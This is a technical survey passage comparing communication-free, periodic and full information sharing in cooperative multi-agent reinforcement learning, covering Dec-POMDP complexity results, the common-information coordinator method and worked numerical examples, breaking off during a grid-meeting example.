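# Communication-free versus periodic global information sharing in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning

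## The problem and the ways of sharing information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives some input from its environment, picks an action and collects a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that turns inputs into actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Many set-ups discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

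Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several learners in one environment. In cooperative settings, they all receive the same reward. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of rovers on Mars that carry out separate experiments and then have to meet. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, begin with two robots pushing a box together, where talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing. In both examples, each machine relies mainly on its own sensors. The designers of such a team have to decide whether its members share nothing, share everything at every step, or send a full update periodically. Partial views lower the team's reward, while communication takes time and bandwidth and makes the team dependent on its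 links.

An agent in this literature is a program or a robot's controller. It "knows" something if that information is an input to its policy or follows from the inputs.

### The standard model

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a tuple of nine parts. With Ωᵢ for the observation sets, the tuple is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

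- I is the set of n agents.
- S is the set of states of the environment, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive. One observation from each agent makes up a joint observation **o**.
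- O(**o**, **a**, s′) is the probability of joint observation **o** once joint action **a** has led to state s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The team earns R(s, **a**), the state changes according to T, and O determines the new joint observation. Agent i receives only its own component, oᵢ.

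Agent i chooses its actions using only its local history hᵢ, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each such history. The policy does not take the state or the observations and actions of teammates as input. The learning algorithm uses rewards to improve the policy, but the policy does not use them to choose actions. The team's joint policy is therefore a product, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), and the aim is to find the set of local policies with the highest expected return from the start. This is much harder than the single-agent problem in a precise complexity-theoretic sense.

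Some researchers train policies that react only to the latest observation, but Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. Goldman and Zilberstein's running example shows why. Two robots on a grid have to meet as fast as possible, but neither sees the other, and a move sometimes fails. The most a robot can do is choose its next move based on the sequence of positions it has passed through, assuming that its partner is following the other half of the same plan.

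A local observation is what one agent receives, the joint observation is all the local observations together, and the global state is the full description of the environment, which the joint observation may not fully determine. In HearSee, a test environment from *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022), two agents have to reach a landmark. One observes the landmark's position but not its own, while the other observes both agents' positions but not the landmark's. Together, their observations give the positions of both agents and the landmark. On Goldman and Zilberstein's grid, by contrast, the robots may be unable to sense the terrain, in which case communication between them cannot reveal it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) uses the term collective observability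 for the case where the joint observation always determines the state. Some papers write "state" when they mean the joint observation, so a claim that agents share "global" information can refer to either.

### Two harms of a limited view

An agent with a limited view may not know the state or what its teammates know. A single-move game separates these two problems. A hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two agents each have a private sensor that gives the correct value 70% of the time, with independent errors. Each agent names a value, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if both name the correct one.

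| What the agents do | Calculation | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each names its own reading | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Both name a value fixed in advance | chance that the state has that value | 0.50 |
| One names the fixed value, the other its reading | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| They pool readings, then name the same value | 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Both receive the state itself | certain | 1.00 |

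Without communication, the pair's best result is 0.50. The remaining options, in which an agent names the opposite of its reading or the two fix different values, all do worse. Choosing at random among options averages their results, so it cannot beat 0.50 either. The best plan is therefore to ignore both sensors. An agent whose reading makes it 70% sure of a 1 should still say 0 if that was the agreement, because its partner will say 0 and the pair earns nothing when only one answer is correct.

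When the agents pool their readings, both readings are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. If the readings match, the agents name that value and earn the reward if it is right. The readings conflict with probability 0.42, which leaves the two values equally likely, so the agents name whichever value they agreed to use for conflicts. That choice is right half the time, which adds 0.21 and brings the probability of earning the reward to 0.70.

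Two readings together are no better a guide to the state than one, which is right 70% of the time. The gain from 0.50 to 0.70 therefore comes entirely from repairing the second harm, because each agent now knows what the other will say. The remaining gap from 0.70 to 1.00 is due to the first harm, which only better information about the state can remove. With more sensors, pooling reduces both harms. Three agents who follow a majority vote of three such readings are all correct 78.4% of the time, against 34.3% if each trusts its own reading and 50% if they all give the same fixed answer.

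The same split appears in benchmark research. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) treats hidden environment state and hidden teammate information as separate sources of difficulty, since an agent can use its memory to work out the state and still learn nothing that helps it coordinate. Researchers usually describe what an agent can infer as its belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, given what it has seen. A single agent needs only its belief about the state to act optimally. Teammates, however, hold different beliefs, and *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to that difference. When the two sensors conflict, one agent puts 70% on 1 and the other puts 30% on it. After pooling, both put 50% on it. Each agent is less sure of the state than before, yet the team does better, because agents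 who followed their own conflicting readings would be certain to fail.

For this to work, each agent must receive the readings, know that the other has them, and know that the other knows this too. Such shared knowledge is common information. Pynadath and Tambe build it into their model by assuming that every message arrives immediately and without error, which is not always true of real radio links.

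### Four regimes while the team acts

The ways of sharing information differ in what an agent's choice may depend on at step t. In a snapshot, every agent receives the global state or the joint observation once. The age of information is the number of steps since the shared information was current.

| Regime | What agent i can use at step t | Age of the shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Communication-free | Its own history only | Nothing shared |
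| Periodic sharing with period k | The snapshots so far, which arrive every k steps, and its own history | 0 to k − 1 steps |
| Triggered sharing | Whatever teammates sent when a rule or a learned gate fired, and its own history | Varies, often without a fixed limit |
| Persistent all-to-all communication | Every agent's history | 0 |

Periodic sharing falls between no communication and constant communication. If the snapshot contains the joint observation, a period of 1 is persistent all-to-all communication. If the period is longer than the episode, agents receive at most one snapshot, at the start.

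Communication-free agents send no messages, but information can still pass between them. A robot that sees its partner turn left learns something about what the partner saw. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. Pynadath and Tambe would say that such a team has no communication, because they use the word only for separate messages that don't change the environment. Agents can also infer information from the structure of the task. For example, if a grid cell has room for only one robot, a robot in that cell knows that its partner is elsewhere.

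A team with free, instant and noiseless communication behaves like a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. Methods for triggered sharing differ in how agents decide when to communicate. Among the methods Amato reviews, IC3Net has each agent learn a yes-or-no gate that decides whether to send a message. In Variance Based Control, an agent asks for help only when its two best actions look almost equally good.

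Faulty links produce another pattern, similar to periodic sharing. Santos and colleagues describe communication by a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given step. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere means no communication, and a matrix of ones means full communication. If every off-diagonal entry is 0.25, each agent receives a given teammate's observation on one step in four on average, as often as with a sharing period of 4. But the gaps are irregular, and the agents may not all receive the same observations at the same step, so common information is harder to establish.

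### Sharing while the team learns

All of this concerns execution, when agents act on their finished policies. Engineers often train a team in a simulator, where the full state and everyone's observations are freely available, and then deploy it where they are not. Goldman and Zilberstein made the same division for planning, where agents can share everything beforehand but must then each act on what they see. Amato sorts methods by the information available in each phase. Decentralised training and execution gives each learner only its own data throughout. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses joint information only during training. Centralised training and execution uses it in both phases.

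Four algorithms recur in the experiments on this subject, and all four normally produce policies that act without communication.

Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent a table or network Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), an estimate of the return that follows if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After each step the agent moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of its best next action:

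Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the next actions aᵢ′. The agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because its teammates are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and the method may never converge.

QMIX also learns one Qᵢ per agent, but trains them together. A mixing network combines them into one estimate for the team and can take the global state as an extra input. Its weights on the agents' estimates cannot be negative, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers the team's estimate. If each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, their joint action therefore also maximises the team's estimate. The agents do not need the mixing network after training. The restriction on the weights means that QMIX can misestimate the team's value when the best action for one agent depends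 on what another does at the same moment.

The other two methods, independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward to guide the updates. In IPPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's own history. In MAPPO, the critic uses joint information, and the agents need the critic only during training. Amato counts even standard implementations of IPPO as centralised training because all agents share one network.

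Centralised training does not remove the limits on what an agent knows when it acts. In the two-sensor game, a communication-free pair cannot score above 0.50 even with centralised training. Such training might help the pair find the better of two stable plans. If both agents follow their sensors, they score 0.49, and neither can gain by changing alone, because the score drops to 0.35 if only one switches to a fixed answer. Both must switch to reach 0.50. But Amato reports that methods with a centralised critic often perform about the same as independent ones, and sometimes worse.

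Methods that send messages during execution mostly need them during training too, according to *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), for instance, each policy takes the other agents' messages as input alongside its own history. The channel can differ between the two phases. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained agents that exchanged real-valued signals, with corrections passed back from receiver to sender, and then reduced the signals to discrete messages for execution.

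The labels papers use are a poor guide to whether agents share information during training or execution. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026), agents "periodically exchange information" with a few neighbours as part of training, and each agent merges what its neighbours have learned into its own model. An agent can receive a neighbour's network weights at regular intervals without ever receiving that neighbour's observations during execution. Many papers on "fully decentralised" learning assume messages in both phases. Researchers often classify the Multi-Agent Transformer as centralised training with decentralised execution, but it needs every agent's observation to act.

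### Measuring what sparse sharing recovers

To compare regimes across tasks one needs a common scale. If V stands for the expected return, then

share of the gap closed = (V with sparse sharing − V with none) / (V with full sharing − V with none).

The share of the gap closed is 0 when sparse sharing does no better than no sharing, and 1 when it does as well as full sharing. Suppose the two agents play the sensor game with a new state and new readings at every step, and pool their readings every fourth step. They score 0.70 on the step when they pool and 0.50 on each of the other three, an average of 0.55, which closes 25% of the gap. If the state and readings instead stay the same for four steps and the agents pool at the first, they can keep naming the pooled answer and score 0.70 throughout, so pooling every fourth step closes the whole gap.

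A score's percentage of the full-sharing value can be misleading. In the first case it is 0.55 / 0.70, or 79%, which seems high, but a pair that never communicates already reaches 71%. Adding a bonus of 10 to every step does not change the problem, but it raises these figures to 98.6% and 98.1%, while the share of the gap closed stays at 25%. When returns are negative, a worse result gives a higher percentage. Santos and colleagues tested IQL on HearSee with links of random quality. Agents limited to their own observations averaged −114.5, and agents with a model that predicted the missing observations averaged −29.6. The worse result is 387% of the better one. Foerster and colleagues divided their scores by the best average reward achievable with access to the true state. This measures how close a team comes to that maximum, but a reader also needs the silent team's score to tell how much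 the messages contributed.

The share of the gap closed is unreliable when full sharing brings almost no gain, because the denominator is then close to zero and small random differences between training runs can change the result greatly. Santos and colleagues, for example, left out some standard scenarios because sharing observations gave no advantage there even with perfect links. The result also depends on what counts as full sharing. In the sensor game with a new state each step, sharing a snapshot of the state itself every second step gives an average of 0.75. That closes 125% of the gap if full sharing means pooled readings at every step, but 50% if it means the state at every step.

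## What has been proved about sharing

Proofs in this field concern the highest return that any joint policy can reach under a given regime for sharing information during execution, and how much computation it takes to find that policy. Most of the proofs assume that a planner who knows the whole model of the task chooses every agent's policy in advance, so planning is centralised even when the agents will not communicate during execution.

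### Planning for a silent team

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that reaches a given expected return is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every other problem in NEXP. Some of those provably need more than polynomial time, so no algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that finding an approximate answer is, in general, just as hard.

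Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. In a four-step episode, each agent acts after zero, one, two or three observations, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible observation histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions for each history, so each agent has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies and the pair has 2³⁰ joint policies, about a billion. With a fifth step, the pair has 2⁶², about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

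The number of policies does not fully explain the difficulty, because a single controller that receives both observations has more policies and is easier to plan for. It faces 85 joint histories in four steps and has four joint actions after each, which gives 4⁸⁵ policies, about 10⁵¹. Its planner can work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each history separately. A planner for a silent team has to choose the rules for all histories of both agents together, because an agent's best action depends on what its partner is about to do, and that depends on observations the agent has not seen.

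A team with free, instant and reliable messages can plan like the single controller, because all agents hold the same history and can compute the same joint action. Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty of planning depends on the price of messages and on whether the joint observation determines the state:

| Does the joint observation determine the state? | No messages, or messages at a price | Free messages |
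|---|---|---|
| Always | NEXP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Not always | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are easier than NEXP-complete ones, though nobody has proved it. In the upper row, the agents' observations together reveal the state, so planning without communication is hard only because agents don't know what their teammates have seen. The lower row is the usual case, in which a team can pool all its observations and still be unsure of the state, as Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) stress in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*.

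"Polynomial" in the table means polynomial in the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or about 9.8 million, so planning for a large team can require a lot of computation even with perfect communication.

### Messages at a price

Goldman and Zilberstein note that communication uses bandwidth, may reveal information to competitors, and requires agents to compute what to send. Their model adds two parts to the Dec-POMDP tuple, a set of possible messages and a function that gives the amount each message subtracts from the team's reward. The set includes an empty message, which subtracts nothing. Each agent has one policy for choosing messages and another for choosing actions, and both use the agent's own observations and the messages it has received. The team maximises its reward after the deductions for its messages.

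Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are free, it is optimal to send every observation at every step. A team that shares all its observations can reproduce the behaviour of any other team, because each agent can work out which messages its teammates would have sent and how it would have responded. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that reporting observations is enough for optimal control even when messages have a cost. They also proved that allowing communication doesn't change the problem's worst-case difficulty, partly because a team whose messages are too expensive to use faces the same problem as a team that can't communicate. For this reason, Oliehoek and colleagues describe a team without communication as one whose messages have infinite cost.

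In the two-sensor game, the agents score 0.50 without messages and 0.70 when both share their readings. One message is enough to reach 0.70, because agent 1 can report its reading and both agents can name it. If each message lowers the score by c, this plan scores 0.70 − c, which is better than 0.50 if c is below 0.20.

The pair can do better if agent 1 sends a message only when it reads a 1, and agent 2 interprets silence as a 0. The pair still scores 0.70 but loses c only half the time, so it earns 0.70 − c/2 on average, and communication is worthwhile for c up to 0.40. This works only if the link never fails, since agent 2 would mistake a lost message for a reading of 0.

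### Delay and the best achievable return

Information that arrives late is still useful, and Oliehoek and colleagues proved that a shorter delay can never lower the optimal value. They work with Q-value functions, which give the expected return from taking a joint action after a given joint history and acting optimally from then on. Q* is this function for a team that never communicates. Q_BG is the function for a team whose members learn each other's observations one step late, and Q_POMDP the one for a team that shares them immediately. Q_MDP assumes that the team sees the state itself. They proved that

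Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP.

The proof uses a general version in which observations arrive k steps late. A delay of 0 gives Q_POMDP, a delay of 1 gives Q_BG, and a delay as long as the episode gives Q*. A team with a delay of k steps can hold every report back for one more step and then follow any plan designed for a delay of k + 1. It can therefore use all the slower team's plans and some others, so its best plan is at least as good. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which may be zero.

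By the same argument, some sharing periods are always at least as good as others. A team with period 4 can copy a team with period 8 by ignoring every other snapshot, so it can always do at least as well. The argument also bounds the value of periodic sharing. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) defines k-step delayed sharing as each agent having its teammates' histories up to step t − k. Periodic sharing with period k is never more than k − 1 steps behind, so its optimal value lies between the value with a constant delay of k − 1 steps and the value with complete sharing.

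A shorter sharing period guarantees an optimum at least as good as a longer one's only if the longer period is a multiple of the shorter. With periods of 2 and 3, for example, which is better depends on the task. If the only reward in an episode comes at step 3, counting from step 0, a team with period 3 has a fresh snapshot at that step, while a team with period 2 has one that is a step old.

### The imaginary coordinator

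Unlike these comparisons, *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a method for finding the best plan when agents share some of their information. The method, called the common-information approach, replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator that sees only the information all agents share.

A single-move problem shows how a common signal can simplify the search for the best strategies. Two agents see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each chooses an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four signal combinations, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 256. Alternatively, a coordinator can see the common signal and give each agent a rule for turning its private signal into an action. There are four such rules per agent, and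 so 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the common signal, so it evaluates 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

For tasks with many steps, the method works as follows:

1. Divide what each agent knows at step t into common information Cₜ, which every agent has, and private information, which consists of its own observations and actions that the team has not shared.
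2. The coordinator looks at Cₜ and gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from private information to an action. The agent applies it to what it privately knows.
3. Treat the coordinator as a single agent with a partial view. Its hidden state consists of the environment's state and everyone's private information. Its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents add to the common information.
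4. Compute the coordinator's belief Πₜ, the probability of each hidden state given Cₜ and the prescriptions so far. Then work backwards from the last step, choosing for each possible belief the prescriptions with the highest expected reward now and later.
5. Remove the coordinator. Its calculations use only common information, so every agent can do them and arrive at the same prescriptions.

Nayyar and colleagues proved that each joint policy of the original team corresponds to a coordinator's strategy with the same expected result, and vice versa, so solving the coordinator's problem solves the team's. They also proved that an agent can act optimally using only its private information and Πₜ, so it never needs the full common history.

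Mahajan and Mannan explain why the coordinator has to choose functions rather than actions. All agents can follow the same plan only if it depends on something they all know. But if the coordinator used that common knowledge to choose actions directly, the agents' private information would go unused. In the two-sensor game, an agent's possible prescriptions are to name its reading, name the opposite, always name 0 or always name 1. This gives 16 pairs of prescriptions, and the best scores 0.50. Once the agents pool their readings, they have no private information left, so each prescription is just an action and the coordinator is an ordinary single controller.

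The approach assumes that the shared memory never loses anything, because the coordinator updates its belief from one step to the next. It also assumes that every agent receives everything in the memory. A snapshot that reaches only some of the team isn't common information, so the coordinator can't use it.

Choosing functions also makes each step of the calculation much harder. Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi criticise the method for this reason in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (2026) and propose an alternative for delayed sharing. They give each agent its own value function and two beliefs, one from everything the agent knows and one from the common information. Each agent then optimises over actions while its teammates' policies stay fixed. This produces person-by-person optimal plans, which no agent can improve by changing only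 its own policy. Such plans may not be the best for the team. The plan that scores 0.49 in the two-sensor game is one example, and Mahajan and Mannan warn that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large in other problems.

Nayyar and colleagues cover the case where agents share nothing. The coordinator then receives no observations, so it plans all prescriptions in advance. The method still works, although it loses most of its advantage. This answers another objection from Charalambous and colleagues, that the single calculation fails in this case.

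### Periodic sharing as a special case

Periodic sharing is the case of this model in which the agents add nothing to the shared memory for k − 1 steps and everything on the k-th. The common information is then the complete joint history up to the last snapshot, and each agent's private information is what it has seen and done since. An agent can therefore act optimally using only Πₜ and its own history since the last snapshot. An earlier method for periodic sharing chose the agents' rules for a whole period at once. Nayyar and colleagues improve on it by choosing the rules one step at a time. In their version, the agents share after acting, so the shared information is between 1 and k steps old when they use it, one step older than if snapshots arrived before the agents acted.

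A snapshot empties the private histories. With two possible observations per step, an agent has 2ᵈ possible private observation sequences d steps after a snapshot. Its own actions add no further possibilities, because they follow from its observations and the prescriptions. With two actions, it has 2 to the power 2ᵈ possible prescriptions, which is 2 at the snapshot, 16 after two steps, 65,536 after four and about 10¹⁵⁴ after nine. A snapshot every 5 steps limits this number to 65,536 per agent. Without communication, private histories keep growing until the episode ends.

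The benefit of sharing also depends on what the snapshot contains. If it is the joint observation, the coordinator still has only a belief about the state, and that belief depends on the whole shared history. If it is the global state, the earlier history no longer matters and planning can restart from a known state. A 100-step task with period 5 then splits into 20 blocks of five steps. For the two agents with two actions and two observations, each block still allows 2⁶² pairs of policies from each starting state. A silent agent in the same task has about 10³⁰ possible histories, and the number of its policies is 2 raised to that power.

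### A worked example

The effect of the period is easy to calculate when agents see only snapshots of the state. Suppose a hidden state is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. All agents see the state every k steps. At every step, each agent names a value, and the team earns 1 if all of them name the current state.

Let p_d be the probability that the state still matches a snapshot of age d. One step later it matches if it matched before and did not flip, or if it did not match and flipped:

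p_{d+1} = 0.9 p_d + 0.1 (1 − p_d) = 0.1 + 0.8 p_d.

The distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. Since p₀ = 1, this gives p_d = (1 + 0.8ᵈ)/2, which is 0.90 after one step, 0.82 after two and 0.66 after five. The snapshot always remains a better guess than its opposite, so the best plan is for everyone to keep naming it until the next one. Averaging over ages 0 to k − 1 gives the team's reward per step:

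| Period k | Snapshots per 100 steps | Average reward per step | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.836 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.723 | 45% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.624 | 25% |
| No snapshots | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

A team that receives a tenth of the snapshots keeps 45% of the benefit of receiving them all. Each snapshot adds 0.5 to the expected reward at its own step, 0.4 at the next, 0.32 at the one after, and so on, for a total of at most 2.5. When snapshots arrive close together, each adds less in total, because the next one replaces it while it is still useful.

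These percentages depend on how fast the state changes, so a period is long or short only relative to that speed. With a period of 10, the team closes 91% of the gap if the state flips with probability 0.01 per step. If it flips with probability 0.5, a snapshot is useless one step later and the team closes only 10%.

The agents in this example all hold the same old snapshot, so they never disagree, and their errors come only from not knowing the current state. Suppose that two such agents each get a private reading of the state five steps after a snapshot, correct 70% of the time. Each reading is more reliable than the snapshot, which is right 66% of the time. But if both agents name their readings, they are both right only 49% of the time, whereas if both name the snapshot's value, they are both right 66% of the time. Under the best prescription, each agent therefore ignores its newer and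 better information because its teammate doesn't have it.

### When sharing makes learning tractable

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, used the common-information approach to study how much time and data a learning algorithm needs. Their setting includes games in which agents have different rewards, and Dec-POMDPs are the case in which all agents have the same reward. They proved that, under certain conditions, sharing makes learning tractable in the sense that the time and data needed are quasi-polynomial. This means they grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

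One condition is that joint observations must be informative about the state. The distributions of joint observations under any two beliefs about the state must differ by at least γ times the difference between the beliefs, for some γ above 0. Liu and Zhang call this γ-observability. A sensor that reports the state with probability γ and a random value otherwise satisfies it. The 70% sensors in the earlier game work this way, with γ = 0.4. Having two of them doesn't raise γ above 0.4, for the same reason that two readings were no better a guide than one.

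The agents must also share enough information that beliefs about the state and private information, given the common information, don't depend on the agents' past policies. Otherwise, the calculation can't work backwards from the last step, because the beliefs at each step would depend on earlier choices that haven't yet been calculated. Liu and Zhang proved that with only observability or only a favourable sharing structure, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

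Sharing does not reduce the total number of histories. If agents remember everything, the number of possible common histories times the number of possible private ones still grows exponentially with time, however the agents divide their information between the two. What sharing allows is compression. When observations are informative, old ones soon stop mattering to the belief about the state, so the algorithm can keep a short window of recent common information and discard the rest with little loss. The resulting bound on time and data is

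(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε))) × log(1/δ),

where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, H is the horizon, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the probability of failure and C is an unspecified constant. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by a fixed factor. But the bound is far too large to predict the cost of a real training run. Take two agents with two actions each, the two 70% sensors, two states, ten steps and an error of 0.1. If C is 1, the bound is about 10³⁵⁷.

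The bound also applies to finding an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Finding the best joint policy is harder, since even with two agents, choosing the best pair of prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard. Liu and Zhang avoid this by assuming extra structure. For instance, it is enough that only one agent at a time affects the state and the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent, or that the agents form a hierarchy in which each one knows everything private to those below it.

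Periodic sharing is not among the five sharing structures for which they prove these results. The five include complete sharing, sharing with a one-step delay, and sharing with longer delays when actions do not affect the state. With periodic sharing, the agents' actions between snapshots usually change the state in ways that depend on private observations, so the common belief depends on the agents' policies and the second condition fails. That condition holds in the flipping-state example only because no agent's action affects the state.

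### Who has to know what

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, extended these results to agents that learn when to communicate as well as how to act. They start from the information structure, meaning who knows what and when. The structure is quasi-classical if, whenever agent A's action can affect agent B, B knows everything A knew when it acted. It is strictly quasi-classical if B also knows the action. If the structure is not quasi-classical, an agent can see the effects of a teammate's decision without knowing what it was based on.

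Liu and colleagues studied a model in which agents have some sharing built in and can share more at a penalty. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard in general if the built-in sharing is not quasi-classical, even when joint observations are informative. This is because large penalties can stop the agents from sharing the extra information that would make the sharing quasi-classical.

For quasi-classical problems, quasi-polynomial time and data are enough under several sharing structures, as long as the single-step choice of prescriptions is tractable. The proof splits each step into a communication step and an action step, and adds some past actions to the common information. This makes the common beliefs independent of the agents' policies, so the algorithms of Liu and Zhang apply with small changes.

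The result needs further conditions, and Liu and colleagues proved that dropping any one of them makes the problem NP-hard or PSPACE-hard in general. Agents must not base later decisions on actions that had no effect on the state. Whichever agent is left out, the observations of the others must be enough to detect any difference in the state. An agent may use only common information to decide whether to send something, although what it sends can be private.

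This last condition prevents agents from giving silence a meaning, as agent 1 did in the two-sensor game by sending a message only when it read a 1. If agent 1 has to decide before considering its reading, it should either always send it or never send it. Always sending is worthwhile only up to a message cost of 0.20, whereas sending only when it read a 1 was worthwhile up to 0.40. In this game, the condition that makes learning tractable therefore lowers the team's reward at every message cost below 0.40.

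Under this definition, the structure is quasi-classical when the period is 2 and snapshots arrive before the agents act. One step after a snapshot, each agent knows everything its teammates knew when they last acted, and the next snapshot arrives one step later. With a period of 3, an agent two steps after a snapshot sees the effects of actions that its teammates based on private observations from the step before, so the structure is no longer quasi-classical unless actions have no effect on what others see. Most useful periods are longer than 2, so these guarantees don't cover them. Some problems with longer periods may still be tractable, because the hardness proofs concern the worst cases.

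### Optimal plans and learned policies

These guarantees also don't cover centralised training with decentralised execution, where a team might train with a joint critic and then act without communicating. Liu and Zhang mention centralised training as a common form of information sharing, but in their theorems the agents use the common information to choose their actions.

Communication can also make a good policy harder to learn. More information cannot lower the optimal return, because an optimal team can ignore whatever it doesn't need. But a learning algorithm has to find out what to ignore, and extra inputs give it more situations to explore and more ways to respond to each. With limited training, it may learn a worse policy than it would have from less information.

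The experiments of Liu and colleagues include an example. They trained agents on two small benchmarks with 20 random seeds each, and compared full sharing with a baseline that they label "no sharing", in which agents still receive each other's information one step late. On Dec-Tiger, in which two agents must avoid opening the door that hides a tiger, full sharing did better at every horizon they tried. On a three-by-three grid, it did better at short horizons but worse at long ones:

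| Horizon on the grid | One-step-delayed sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

By the delay theorem, the optimal value with full sharing is at least as high as with a one-step delay, so the low scores at horizons 8 and 10 come from the learning algorithm. The full-sharing scores are enough to show this without the theorem. Rewards in these experiments are never negative, so a team with ten steps could follow the policy it learned at horizon 4, take any actions in the remaining six steps, and still expect at least 0.48.

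## Small problems solved exactly

The grid experiment by Liu and colleagues measured the value of shared information together with a learning algorithm's ability to use it. Exact planning isolates the value of the information. A planner starts from the complete model of a small task and computes the highest expected return that any joint policy can reach under a given way of sharing. This involves no training runs or random seeds, so the difference between two such optimal values is what the extra information is worth in that task. Planning for a team that cannot communicate is so hard that this works only for very small problems, usually with two agents. Where exact planning takes too long, researchers often use approximate planners or simulation.

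### Two agents trying to meet

*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2008) adds communication to the problem of two robots that have to meet on a grid, here with 10 × 10 cells. At each step, a robot stays where it is or tries to move one cell, which succeeds with probability p. Each robot knows its own position, and the pair receives a penalty for every step until both are in the same cell. Either robot can start an exchange, which carries a fixed penalty and reveals both current positions, and therefore the full global state, to both robots.

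Both agents know where they both start, and they agree to meet halfway along a shortest path between them. If moves never failed, they would arrive together without needing to communicate. But moves sometimes fail, so one agent usually gets ahead and the original meeting point is no longer halfway between them. After sharing information, they can choose a new one.

The expected duration of a silent walk has an exact formula. Let T(d₁, d₂) be the expected number of steps when the agents are d₁ and d₂ cells from the meeting point, and let q = 1 − p. Then

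T(d₁, d₂) = 1 + p² T(d₁ − 1, d₂ − 1) + pq T(d₁ − 1, d₂) + pq T(d₁, d₂ − 1) + q² T(d₁, d₂).

When one agent has already arrived, the other needs d/p steps on average. If both are one cell away and p is 0.4, each needs 2.5 steps on average, but the pair needs 3.44 because both agents have to arrive.

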